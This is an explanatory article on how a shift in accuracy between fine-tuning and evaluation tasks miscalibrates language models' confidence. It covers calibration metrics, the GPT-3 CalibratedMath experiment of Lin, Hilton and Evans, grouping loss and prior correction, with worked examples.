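# Label-distribution shift between fine-tuning and evaluation tasks as a cause of miscalibration in language models

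## Calibration, trained confidence and the accuracy distribution

A language model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. This confidence is often unreliable without special training, so researchers fine-tune the model by training it further on questions, its own answers and labels showing which answers were correct. Label-distribution shift is a difference between the model's accuracy on those training questions and its accuracy on later questions. It is one of several reasons why confidence that matched the model's accuracy in training can be far off later.

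### Measuring confidence

Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with 80 percent confidence. It is calibrated if eight are right, overconfident if only five are right, and underconfident if all ten are right. More generally, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct.

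P(correct | confidence = p) = p

The probability on the left is taken over a population of questions, and a different population can give a different result. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, points out that classifiers in general are calibrated with respect to a particular distribution and are unlikely to stay calibrated on another.

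A slightly richer example illustrates the usual measures. A model gives ten answers. It assigns confidence 0.9 to five of them, of which four are right, and 0.3 to the other five, of which two are right.

Calibration error sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

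calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |mean confidence in bin b − accuracy in bin b|

This average gap, usually called expected calibration error (ECE), is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.3 − 0.4| = 0.1 here. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into bins of equal width, while other researchers put an equal number of answers in each bin, so values from different papers are not strictly comparable.

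The signed gap is simpler:

signed gap = mean confidence − accuracy

In the example, the signed gap is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 because overconfidence in the upper bin cancels underconfidence in the lower one. The signed gap shows the direction of an error, which calibration error does not, but a gap of zero does not mean the model is calibrated.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence c and the correctness label y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

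Brier score = (1/n) Σ (c − y)²

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Suppose a model gives five answers at 0.9 confidence, four of them right, and five at 0.3, two of them right. At 0.9, the right answers contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. At 0.3, the right answers contribute 0.49 each and the wrong ones 0.09 each. The total is 2.10, which gives a score of 0.21 over the ten answers.

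AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, meaning how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, writes it as a probability over randomly drawn pairs, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the two tie in 10. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. A random ranking would give 0.5 on average and a perfect one would give 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would ruin the calibration without changing AUROC.

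Now compare a predictor that outputs 0.6 for each of the same ten answers.

| Predictor | Calibration error | Signed gap | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The constant predictor is perfectly calibrated but does not show which answers to trust. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to ECE, which does not separate calibrated but uninformative forecasts from discriminating ones. Real systems can also differ in calibration while discriminating about equally well. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), two sources of confidence for the same forecasting model had AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but calibration errors of 0.044 and 0.093. The model's written confidence had the larger error, and forecasts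 it put at 0.93 came true 70 percent of the time.

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the scores of a constant predictor, a model that always outputs confidence q and has accuracy a. Its calibration error is |a − q| and its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). If q stays at 0.6 while accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.9, calibration error rises from 0 to 0.3, but the Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.18. So a better Brier score on an easier dataset does not show that the model is better calibrated.

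Within one dataset the Brier score has a virtue that calibration error lacks: it is a proper scoring rule. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, define a proper scoring rule as one whose expected value is best when confidence equals the true probability of being right. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

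which is smallest at q = p. Squaring matters. Under the plain absolute difference, a model with a 70 percent chance of being right would get the best expected score by claiming certainty. The other common proper rule is the log score, also known as cross-entropy loss, which is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Most confidence training minimises one of these two.

The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, 0.8 has odds of 4 and log-odds of about 1.39, and 0.2 has odds of 1/4 and log-odds of about −1.39. Networks typically compute confidence on the log-odds scale, as an unbounded number (the logit) that a sigmoid function turns into a probability. Equal steps in log-odds produce unequal steps in probability. Adding 1.39 to the log-odds raises a probability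 of 0.5 to 0.8, but raises 0.8 only to 0.94.

### Training a model to give its confidence

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) shows how much training can matter. The study asked ten open-weight models to estimate their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Before fine-tuning, the models' stated estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with their true accuracy. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.73 on held-out topics, though part of the difference may come from the format, since the later estimates came from a probe rather than from text.

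Researchers use three main methods. In the first, the model writes its confidence as text, either as a number ("61%") or as a word that stands for a range of probabilities. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 this way on arithmetic, in the experiment that identified the effect of label-distribution shift. They used supervised learning, with a target confidence for the model to reproduce in each training example. Damani and colleagues used reinforcement learning. Their model gave an answer and a confidence, and its reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence. Users can read written confidence directly, without access to the model's internals.

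The second method takes the probability of a token, the unit of text (a word or part of one) that a model produces at each step. After the question and the proposed answer comes a prompt such as "True/False:", and confidence is

P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, its confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The alternative, using the probability of the answer's own words, works badly for free-form answers because a correct claim can be phrased in many ways, and the model may give each phrasing a low probability. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked the True/False question with lettered options. They found that the resulting confidence, which they call P(True), was fairly well calibrated even without fine-tuning when the prompt included worked examples.

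The third option is a probe, a small predictor that turns the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, into a probability. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) tests two versions. The simpler one trains only a small network on the language model's last layer and leaves the language model unchanged. The second also adjusts the language model through LoRA, a technique that adds a small number of trainable weights. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues found this adjustment necessary for good performance on open-ended questions. Kadavath and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the question alone, before the model answers, whether the model would get it right.

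The methods overlap. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a procedure that trains a probe and then fine-tunes the model to write the probe's scores as text. For Qwen3-14B, this cut the calibration error of the written confidence from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar material and from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar material.

### What the model learns to predict

Every method of training confidence requires a choice of target. The target can be the outcome of a single answer, 1 if correct and 0 if not, or the model's average accuracy on a task family, a group of questions of one type and difficulty. If a model gets 21 of 100 subtractions of a certain length right, the family target is 0.21 for all 100, including the 21 it got right.

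Lin and colleagues trained written confidence on the model's average accuracy across a family of questions, and the probability of the "True" token on whether each answer was correct. They acknowledge that family accuracy can be a poor label for an individual question. The equation 10 × 10 = 100 may get a low label because most two-digit multiplications are hard for the model. Outcome labels avoid this problem, but each is a single noisy sample.

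Outcome labels and family-level labels can lead to the same confidence in expectation. Suppose a predictor can tell only which family a question belongs to. If it is trained with a proper scoring rule on 21 ones and 79 zeros from one family, it will settle on 0.21, just as it would if trained on the family label. The results differ once the predictor can distinguish easy questions from hard ones within a family, because only outcome labels train it to assign them different confidences.

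Some targets fall in between and measure the model's accuracy on a single question rather than on a family of questions. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share that was correct. Yax and colleagues used the probability that the model gave to the correct option.

The meaning of "label distribution" depends on the training target. If the target is family accuracy, the label distribution is the accuracy distribution, with some number of examples at 0.05, some at 0.21 and some at 0.9. If the target is the outcome, every label is zero or one, and the base rate, which is the overall share of correct answers, fully describes the distribution. Datasets with different accuracy distributions can therefore have the same base rate. For example, a dataset in which the model gets half of every family right has the same base rate as one in which it gets half the families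 entirely right and the other half entirely wrong. A predictor that is given only the family can do no better than a constant 0.5 on the first dataset, but could be perfect on the second.

An accuracy distribution depends on both the dataset and the model. Lin and colleagues tried smaller models on their arithmetic questions, and these did so poorly that a confidence of 0 percent on every question would have been reasonably calibrated. For GPT-3, the same questions ranged from easy to nearly impossible. Training can also change the distribution for a single model. On a modified version of HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, Damani and colleagues' base model answered 39.7 percent of questions correctly, which rose to 62 to 63 percent after reinforcement learning. If a confidence predictor were fitted to the base model's answers and then applied to the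 trained model's, the accuracy distribution would shift even though the questions were the same. Conversely, a model that gets nearly everything right in both a "hard" training set and an "easy" test set has no label-distribution shift between them.

### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians use "label shift" in a narrower sense, which *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates with a medical example. A hospital trains a pneumonia classifier in August, when 0.1 percent of patients have the disease, and runs it in January during an outbreak. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months. Only the share of patients who have it has changed, so a patient with a cough is much more likely to have pneumonia in January than in August.

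If the label is correctness instead of disease, strict label shift means that the model's accuracy changes but the distribution of confidence scores stays the same among its right answers and among its wrong answers.

Under covariate shift, the mix of questions changes but the chance of a correct answer to any given question does not. For example, a test might have more two-digit additions and fewer five-digit ones. This also raises the base rate, so a change in the base rate is not enough to identify which kind of shift has occurred. Tasche calls covariate shift "rather benign in principle" because a predictor with the right probability for each input needs no change, whereas strict label shift alters those probabilities.

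Content shift is a change in subject, format or concepts, such as a move from subtraction to prime numbers. Nothing else is guaranteed to stay fixed. The model may be right more often on the new material, and its confidence may also depend on features of the questions that no longer indicate difficulty.

Lin and colleagues distinguished two shifts that were both present in their data, one in difficulty and one in content, and called the shift in difficulty a shift in the "label distribution". Label-distribution shift in their sense means any difference in accuracy distribution between fine-tuning and evaluation, whether or not the conditions of strict label shift or covariate shift hold.

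A model that was mostly wrong on its fine-tuning tasks may learn to report low confidence and keep doing so on tasks where it is mostly right, and a model that was mostly right may make the opposite mistake. It is hard to tell when this happens, because the same change in accuracy does not harm calibration if the model has learned to recognise which questions it can answer.

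## The GPT-3 arithmetic experiment that identified the effect

Lin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could learn to state calibrated confidence in its own answers, and whether the calibration would hold on new kinds of question. They fine-tuned the model on addition and subtraction questions, which it mostly got wrong, and then tested it on questions it mostly got right. Its confidence on the test questions was too low. When they repeated the experiment with an even harder training set, the calibration error more than doubled, which they attributed partly to a bigger shift in the "label distribution".

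### The questions

Lin and colleagues wrote CalibratedMath, a test suite of 21 arithmetic tasks in three groups. A program generates the questions and their answers. Most tasks have levels that differ in the number of digits and in how the numbers are formatted ("1000" or "1,000"). Each level is a task family, and addition has 24 of them.

| Group | Tasks | Families | Example questions |
|---|---|---|---|
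| Add-subtract | 7 | 109 | What is 109 − 3? What comes next: 4, 14, 24, 34? |
| Multiply-divide | 8 | 71 | What is 515 mod 8? What is 25% of 1024? |
| Multi-answer | 6 | 16 | Name any prime number smaller than 100. Name two numbers that sum to 25. |

Questions in the Multi-answer group have many correct answers, while those in the other two groups have only one.

Arithmetic suited the experiment because GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on the length of the numbers. The experiment used the 175-billion-parameter version, the largest model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that, with no worked examples in the prompt, this version got 76.9 percent of two-digit additions right, 34.2 percent of three-digit additions, 4 percent of four-digit additions and under 1 percent of five-digit additions. It got 19.8 percent of two-digit multiplications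 right. A confidence predictor therefore had real differences in difficulty to learn. The model also could not succeed just by imitating people's confidence, because the sums that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for GPT-3.

The three groups had very different accuracy distributions. On Add-subtract, GPT-3's accuracy on a question family was most often close to zero, and the median was 21 percent. It did even worse on Multiply-divide. The median was 65 percent on Multi-answer, where a question such as "Name any number larger than 100" has infinitely many right answers. To be calibrated, a model would have to be more confident, on average, on Multi-answer than on the questions it trained on.

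### Training the model

Each training example consisted of a question, GPT-3's own answer and a target confidence. Lin and colleagues kept the answers fixed because they wanted to improve the confidence, not the arithmetic. The target was GPT-3's accuracy on the question's family, which they estimated from 100 sampled questions per family. With 109 families in Add-subtract, this gave a little over 10,000 examples. In one example, GPT-3 correctly answers 897 to 952 − 55, and the target is 61 percent.

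Lin, Hilton and Evans chose family accuracy as a compromise. In the discussion under a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, they explained that scoring written confidence against the true outcome would have required reinforcement learning. In their slides, they call family accuracy a "proxy objective". Xu, Wu and colleagues later criticised the choice in *SaySelf*, describing earlier training methods as limited to binary or "inaccurate group-level confidence estimates".

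Lin and colleagues stopped training early because they knew that training on the proxy targets could eventually make the model's confidences worse. Suppose a family has two questions, and GPT-3 gets one right and the other wrong. The target for both is 0.5. A model that gives confidence 1 to the right answer and 0 to the wrong one has a perfect Brier score, but the training loss penalises it because both confidences are 0.5 away from the target. More training would pull both towards 0.5 and worsen the Brier score. In the experiment, the loss against the targets kept falling while the Brier score on the training questions flattened or rose, so Lin and colleagues stopped after about 2,700 examples.

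They compared the resulting model, called the numbers model below, with three other sources of confidence:

- The answer logit is the probability GPT-3 gives to the words of its own answer, normalised for length. It involves no confidence training at all.
- The indirect logit is the probability of the token "True", which they trained on the outcomes of the same sampled answers with cross-entropy as the loss.
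- The constant baseline gives every answer the same confidence, namely the value with the best Brier score on the training set. That value is the training base rate.

A further version of the model expressed its confidence in one of five words instead of a number.

### Results after training on Add-subtract

Lin and colleagues multiply both scores by 100, so a calibration error of 16.4 is 0.164 on the usual scale. Their bins hold equal numbers of answers. Lower scores are better in every column.

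| Confidence source | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Numbers model | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Answer logit | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |

On Multi-answer, the numbers model had the lowest calibration error by a wide margin, about half that of the constant baseline. It was still much worse calibrated than on its training tasks, and it tended to be underconfident. Lin and colleagues attribute this underconfidence to the model's answers being more likely to be right on Multi-answer than on Add-subtract.

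The two logit methods were very underconfident on Multi-answer. Training labels can't explain this for the answer logit, which had none. The more likely cause is that these questions have many correct answers. GPT-3 may have high confidence that 37 is smaller than 100 and still give "37" a low probability, since dozens of other numbers would be equally correct. A method can therefore be underconfident on these questions without any shift from its training labels, so underconfidence on Multi-answer alone is weak evidence of such a shift.

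The indirect logit avoids the problem of many right answers because it judges one proposed answer at a time, but its calibration error was still larger than the constant baseline's. Lin and colleagues suspect overfitting. Their early-stopping signal depended on a difference between the family targets and the actual outcomes. The indirect logit trains on the outcomes themselves, so they had no equivalent signal for it.

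On Multiply-divide the order is almost reversed. The indirect logit had the lowest calibration error and the numbers model the highest. Lin and colleagues say the numbers model generalises reasonably well here and matches the constant baseline. This is fair for the Brier score (15.5 against 15.3), but the numbers model's calibration error is more than twice the baseline's (19.0 against 8.5). They also point out that Multiply-divide favours the constant baseline, because GPT-3's accuracy there is close to its accuracy on Add-subtract.

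### What the model had learned

The model's success on Multi-answer needs explaining as much as its remaining error does. If it had only memorised a typical Add-subtract confidence, it would have done no better than the constant baseline. Lin and colleagues considered several explanations of what it had learned.

Two results suggest that the model was not just writing out its answer logit as a number. Its stated confidence was far better calibrated than the answer logit on Multi-answer, and on Multiply-divide, Lin and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the two methods' Brier scores across families.

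Another possible explanation is that GPT-3 had learned a few rules of thumb, such as giving low confidence to questions with long numbers. To test this, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the same targets, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format as inputs. They also trained a linear probe to predict whether an answer was right from GPT-3's embedding of the question and answer, a list of numbers that represents the text. The embeddings came from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to measure similarity of meaning.

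| Predictor | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of thumb | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Linear probe | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that rules of thumb cannot fully explain the results, because the fine-tuned model beat them on both groups. The paper bases this comparison on the version that answers in words, which led by under one point in Brier score on Multi-answer. The numbers model had a much larger lead there. On Multiply-divide, however, the numbers model's calibration error of 19.0 was slightly worse than that of the rules of thumb, and the linear probe beat it on both measures. The slides word the conclusion more carefully than the paper's introduction, ruling out only the "heuristics we tested".

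Both of these simpler predictors had calibration errors on Multi-answer within about a point of the constant baseline's 31.1. Their Brier scores were somewhat better than the baseline's 34.1, so they could partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But they did not correct for the difference between low accuracy on the training set and high accuracy on the test set. Of the predictors trained on Add-subtract, only the language model with written confidence corrected for this difference at all.

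Lin and colleagues favor the explanation that GPT-3 already had internal features related to the correctness of its answers, and that fine-tuning taught the model to use them. The evidence is suggestive. When they projected the embeddings of Multiply-divide questions and answers onto two dimensions, using a projection trained for the purpose, right and wrong answers separated reasonably well. The linear probe also carried over to Multiply-divide to some degree. In the slides, they answer "Maybe" to the question of whether the fine-tuned model uses features of the original GPT-3.

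Their other evidence comes from prompting without fine-tuning. For each test question, they put k randomly chosen Add-subtract examples into the prompt with their target confidences, and varied k from 1 to 50. They drew new examples for every question because, with a fixed set, the model tended to copy the confidence from the last example in the prompt. They took a weighted average of the five most probable confidence tokens, whereas the fine-tuning experiments used only the most probable one.

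With few examples, GPT-3 was visibly uncalibrated on both test groups. Its calibration began to improve at around 25 examples, and at 50 it was close to the fine-tuned model's. Fifty examples cover fewer than half of the 109 training families, and Lin and colleagues argue that so few could hardly have taught the model new features that also work on other tasks. More plausibly, the examples showed it which existing features to report. The two methods read off confidence differently, so the comparison is rough. The prompt examples also came from Add-subtract, so prompting and fine-tuning were subject to the same change in accuracy.

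### Swapping the training set

An appendix to the paper describes a second run. Lin and colleagues trained on Multiply-divide, the hardest group, and tested on Add-subtract and Multi-answer.

| Confidence source | Add-subtract: Brier | Add-subtract: calibration error | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | 20.1 | 8.5 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| Numbers model | 17.0 | 9.9 | 36.3 | 40.7 |
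| Answer logit | 15.5 | 14.3 | 37.4 | 33.7 |
| Indirect logit | 17.3 | 15.0 | 43.9 | 49.9 |

The Multi-answer questions and GPT-3's answers to them were the same as before, so the untrained answer logit has identical scores in both runs. The numbers model did far worse than before on Multi-answer, where its calibration error rose from 16.4 to 40.7 and its Brier score from 22.0 to 36.3. In the main text, Lin and colleagues write that written confidence again generalises reasonably well and outperforms the other methods on Multi-answer. For the numbers model, this holds only for the Brier score, which was about one point better than the answer logit's. Its calibration error was worse than the answer logit's and slightly worse than the constant baseline's.

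In the table's caption, they write that "one reason" for the worse calibration is the bigger shift in the label distribution. GPT-3 is less accurate on Multiply-divide, so the training set has very few targets above 50 percent, but most Multi-answer tasks have accuracies in that range.

### How much of the rise the accuracy gap explains

Lin and colleagues give median family accuracies for two of the groups, but calibration over a whole dataset depends on the mean. The means can be calculated from the constant baseline's scores. The constant confidence q equals mean accuracy on the training group, and a is mean accuracy on the test group. The calibration error of a constant predictor is |a − q|, as before, and its Brier score is a(1 − a) + (a − q)². Subtracting the square of the calibration error from the Brier score leaves a(1 − a).

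For Multiply-divide, the baseline from the original run gives a(1 − a) = 0.153 − 0.085² ≈ 0.146, where a is accuracy. The solutions are 0.18 and 0.82, and only 0.18 fits because Multiply-divide was harder for GPT-3 than Add-subtract. For Add-subtract, the baseline from the swapped run gives a(1 − a) = 0.201 − 0.085² ≈ 0.194, so a is about 0.26. For Multi-answer, a(1 − a) is 0.341 − 0.311² ≈ 0.244 in the original run and 0.401 − 0.395² ≈ 0.245 in the swapped run, which gives accuracies of 0.58 and 0.57. The difference comes from rounding in the published scores.

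GPT-3's mean accuracy was about 18 percent on Multiply-divide, 26 percent on Add-subtract and 58 percent on Multi-answer. The 8-point gap between the first two is consistent with the reported difference of 8.5 points. The means are closer together than the medians. From Add-subtract to Multi-answer, the median rises by 44 points and the mean by only 31.

Readers can use these figures to compare the numbers model's calibration error with the change in mean accuracy for every pair of groups that Lin and colleagues tried.

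| Trained on | Tested on | Change in mean accuracy (points) | Calibration error of the numbers model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | Multi-answer | +31.1 | 16.4 |
| Multiply-divide | Multi-answer | +39.5 | 40.7 |
| Add-subtract | Multiply-divide | −8.5 | 19.0 |
| Multiply-divide | Add-subtract | +8.5 | 9.9 |

The swap widened the accuracy gap to Multi-answer by about 8 points, while calibration error rose by 24, so the gap alone does not explain the rise. It does not explain the other two rows either, where an 8.5-point change in accuracy came with a calibration error of 9.9 in one direction and 19.0 in the other. The 19.0 is larger than the model's error across a gap of 31 points.

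The rise in error differed by method. The constant baseline's error rose by 8.4 points, which necessarily equals the growth in the gap. The indirect logit's error rose by 11.5 points, not much more than the gap did. Only the numbers model's error rose by far more.

Mean confidence cannot differ from mean accuracy by more than the calibration error. In the original run, the numbers model's mean confidence on Multi-answer was therefore at least 41 percent. That is at least 15 points above the 26 percent average of its training targets, which suits the easier questions in Multi-answer. If the model had given every answer the same confidence, its Brier score on Multi-answer could have been no lower than a(1 − a), or 24.4, where a is its accuracy. It scored 22.0, so it was also separating right answers from wrong ones on tasks it had never trained on.

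In the swapped run, the same bound allows a mean confidence as low as 16 or 17 percent. If the model was underconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was that low, almost the same as the 18 percent average of its training targets. That would mean the model adjusted to easier questions after training on Add-subtract but not after training on Multiply-divide. The jump in calibration error would then come mostly from this failure to adjust, with a smaller part from the wider gap.

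The label distribution may still have caused the failure, because distributions can differ in more than their means. Add-subtract included some families that GPT-3 handled well (one slide shows a target of 91 percent for 23 − 22), but Multiply-divide had hardly any, so it gave the model few examples of high confidence to learn from. Lin and colleagues suspected that the model could write only percentages that had appeared as targets in training.

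But the swap also changed the content of the training questions to multiplication, division, remainders and fractions, and the model may have learned different signs of difficulty from them. It is not obvious which training group is closer in content to Multi-answer, since multiples and perfect squares resemble Multiply-divide, while pairs of numbers with a given sum resemble Add-subtract. The swap also cut the number of families from 109 to 71 and, at 100 questions per family, the training set from about 10,900 examples to 7,100. The smaller size may not have mattered much if training stopped early again, but the model still trained on fewer kinds of question. The scores have no error bars, and Multi-answer has only 16 families, so a few unusual ones could have moved the results.

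No run varied accuracy and the type of arithmetic separately. Lin and colleagues also describe the size of the content shift inconsistently. In their discussion of future work, they write that content and format "did not shift much", which would make the change in accuracy the most likely cause of the miscalibration. But when they compare their work with earlier studies, they call the move from single-answer to multi-answer questions a much larger shift than the ones in those studies. Later researchers have sometimes designed experiments to remove the accuracy shift. Yax and colleagues, for example, split topics between training and test so that accuracy stayed similar.

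The experiment can no longer be repeated exactly through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* gives January 4, 2024 as the end date for the GPT-3 model used, models fine-tuned from it and the older embedding models. A newer model would have a different accuracy distribution on the same questions. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on addition and found that accuracy still falls as the numbers get longer, but most of the models got many 20-digit sums right, whereas GPT-3 had failed at five digits. A training set as hard for a current model as Add-subtract was for GPT-3 would need much longer numbers or different tasks.

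## When a change in accuracy breaks calibration and when it does not

A change in accuracy harms calibration only when confidence fails to change with it. On the Multi-answer questions, the GPT-3 numbers model's confidence rose, but by less than accuracy did, while the constant baseline's confidence could not rise. Whether confidence follows accuracy depends on how much information the predictor has about each question's difficulty.

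If a predictor's confidence on each question equals its true chance of answering correctly, then about 30 percent of the answers it gives with confidence 0.3 are right. Adding easier questions to the dataset changes how many answers have confidence 0.3, but not the share of them that are right. The same holds at every other level of confidence, so the predictor stays calibrated however the mix of easy and hard questions changes.

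*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves this result for medical prediction models, which doctors often apply to a different mix of patients from the one in the training data. The proof requires that the chance of the outcome for any given input stays the same, as it does under covariate shift, and that the new data contains no kinds of input that the training data lacked.

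Real predictors have only partial information about a question. Call that information z. Training with a proper scoring rule pushes confidence towards the share of right answers among training questions with the same z. If the questions come in families, and z affects the chance of a right answer only by indicating the family, this share is

confidence(z) = Σ P_train(family k | z) × accuracy on family k

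where the sum runs over the families. The accuracies do not depend on the mix of questions, but the weights do. If z identifies the family, one weight is 1, the others are 0, and the training mix has no effect. If z is empty, the weights are the families' shares of the training set, and the sum is the training base rate. Anything in between gives a confidence that partly reflects the training mix.

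### An example with two families

A model gets 10 percent of the questions in family A right and 80 percent of those in family B. The training set is 90 percent A, so the base rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. The test set is 80 percent B, so the base rate there is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.66.

This example compares three predictors, all trained until they are perfectly calibrated on the training set. The family predictor takes the family as input and outputs 0.1 or 0.8. The constant baseline has no input and always outputs 0.17. The length predictor's only input is whether a question is short or long. Length is a cue to the family because 80 percent of B questions are short and 80 percent of A questions are long. Within a family, accuracy does not depend on length.

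The length predictor's confidence follows from counting. These are the figures for 1,000 questions in each dataset.

| Dataset and length | From A | From B | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, short | 180 | 80 | 82 of 260 | 0.315 |
| Training, long | 720 | 20 | 88 of 740 | 0.119 |
| Test, short | 40 | 640 | 516 of 680 | 0.759 |
| Test, long | 160 | 160 | 144 of 320 | 0.450 |

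The predictor learns to output 0.315 for short questions and 0.119 for long ones. On the test set, the model's accuracy is 0.759 on short questions and 0.45 on long ones. Short questions make up 68 percent of the test set, so the predictor's calibration error is 0.68 × 0.444 + 0.32 × 0.331, or about 0.41. The constant baseline always outputs 0.17, and the model's overall accuracy is 0.66, so the baseline's error is 0.49. The family predictor's error is 0.

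So a cue that is right 80 percent of the time removes only about a sixth of the constant baseline's error. The error falls as the cue becomes more reliable, but slowly at first.

| How often the cue indicates the right family | Calibration error on the test set |
|---|---|
| 50 percent (no information) | 0.49 |
| 80 percent | 0.41 |
| 90 percent | 0.30 |
| 95 percent | 0.19 |
| 99 percent | 0.05 |
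| 100 percent | 0 |

This happens because B is rare in training. With a 90 percent cue, the training set contains 90 short questions from A (10 percent of 900) and 90 from B (90 percent of 100). The predictor therefore learns to assign short questions a confidence of 0.45, halfway between the model's accuracies on A and B. On the test set, 97 percent of short questions come from B, and the model gets 78 percent of the short questions right.

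Swapping the training and evaluation datasets turns underconfidence into overconfidence. A length predictor trained on the mostly-B dataset outputs 0.759 and 0.45, but the corresponding shares of correct answers in the evaluation dataset are 0.315 and 0.119, which gives an error of 0.36.

### Errors that cancel in training

All three predictors have zero calibration error on the training set, so measuring calibration there cannot show which of them will fail. The length predictor is calibrated only because its errors cancel. Its confidence of 0.315 on short questions is 0.215 too high for those from A and 0.485 too low for those from B. Per 1,000 training questions, 180 are short questions from A and 80 are short questions from B, and 180 × 0.215 ≈ 80 × 0.485. On the test set, the counts are 40 and 640, so the errors cancel almost not at all.

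Statisticians call the cost of treating different questions alike the grouping loss. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, measured it in language models, using a decomposition that for the Brier score reads

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss is the mean squared difference between confidence and the accuracy at that confidence level. Grouping loss is the mean squared difference between that accuracy and each question's own chance of a right answer. Irreducible loss comes from randomness in individual answers. In the two-family training set, calibration loss is 0 and irreducible loss is 0.097 for all three predictors. Grouping loss is 0 for the family predictor, 0.037 for the length predictor and 0.044 for the constant baseline. The higher a predictor's grouping loss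 here, the more the shift will hurt it.

Chen and colleagues found such hidden errors when they asked Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people. They computed confidence from the consistency of the model's repeated answers, and this confidence was close to the model's accuracy over the whole set. When they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. A test set with a larger share of Indian and Chinese people would therefore show worse calibration, even if the model answered every question as before.

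Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined answers to computer-security questions with confidence between 70 and 80 percent. Mean confidence was 76.1 percent and accuracy was 74.7 percent, so calibration looked good. But accuracy was only 50.0 percent when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6 percent otherwise. Mean confidence was about 76 percent in both groups.

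These figures imply that the uncertain group made up about 39 percent of the answers. If harder questions raised its share to 80 percent, accuracy would drop to about 58 percent while mean confidence would stay near 76 percent.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Suppose a researcher knows that the test base rate is 0.66 but has only the length predictor. The usual remedy is prior correction, which follows from Bayes' rule. In odds form, the rule for an answer with confidence c is

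odds(right | c) = [P(c | right) / P(c | wrong)] × odds(right)

The last factor is the odds of the base rate. The ratio in brackets measures how strongly confidence c indicates a right answer. Under strict label shift, right answers keep their distribution of confidence and so do wrong answers, so the ratio is the same in training and test. Dividing the test equation by the training equation removes it:

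new odds = old odds × [π_test / (1 − π_test)] / [π_train / (1 − π_train)]

where π is the base rate. In log-odds, the correction is a single addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds(π_test) − log-odds(π_train)

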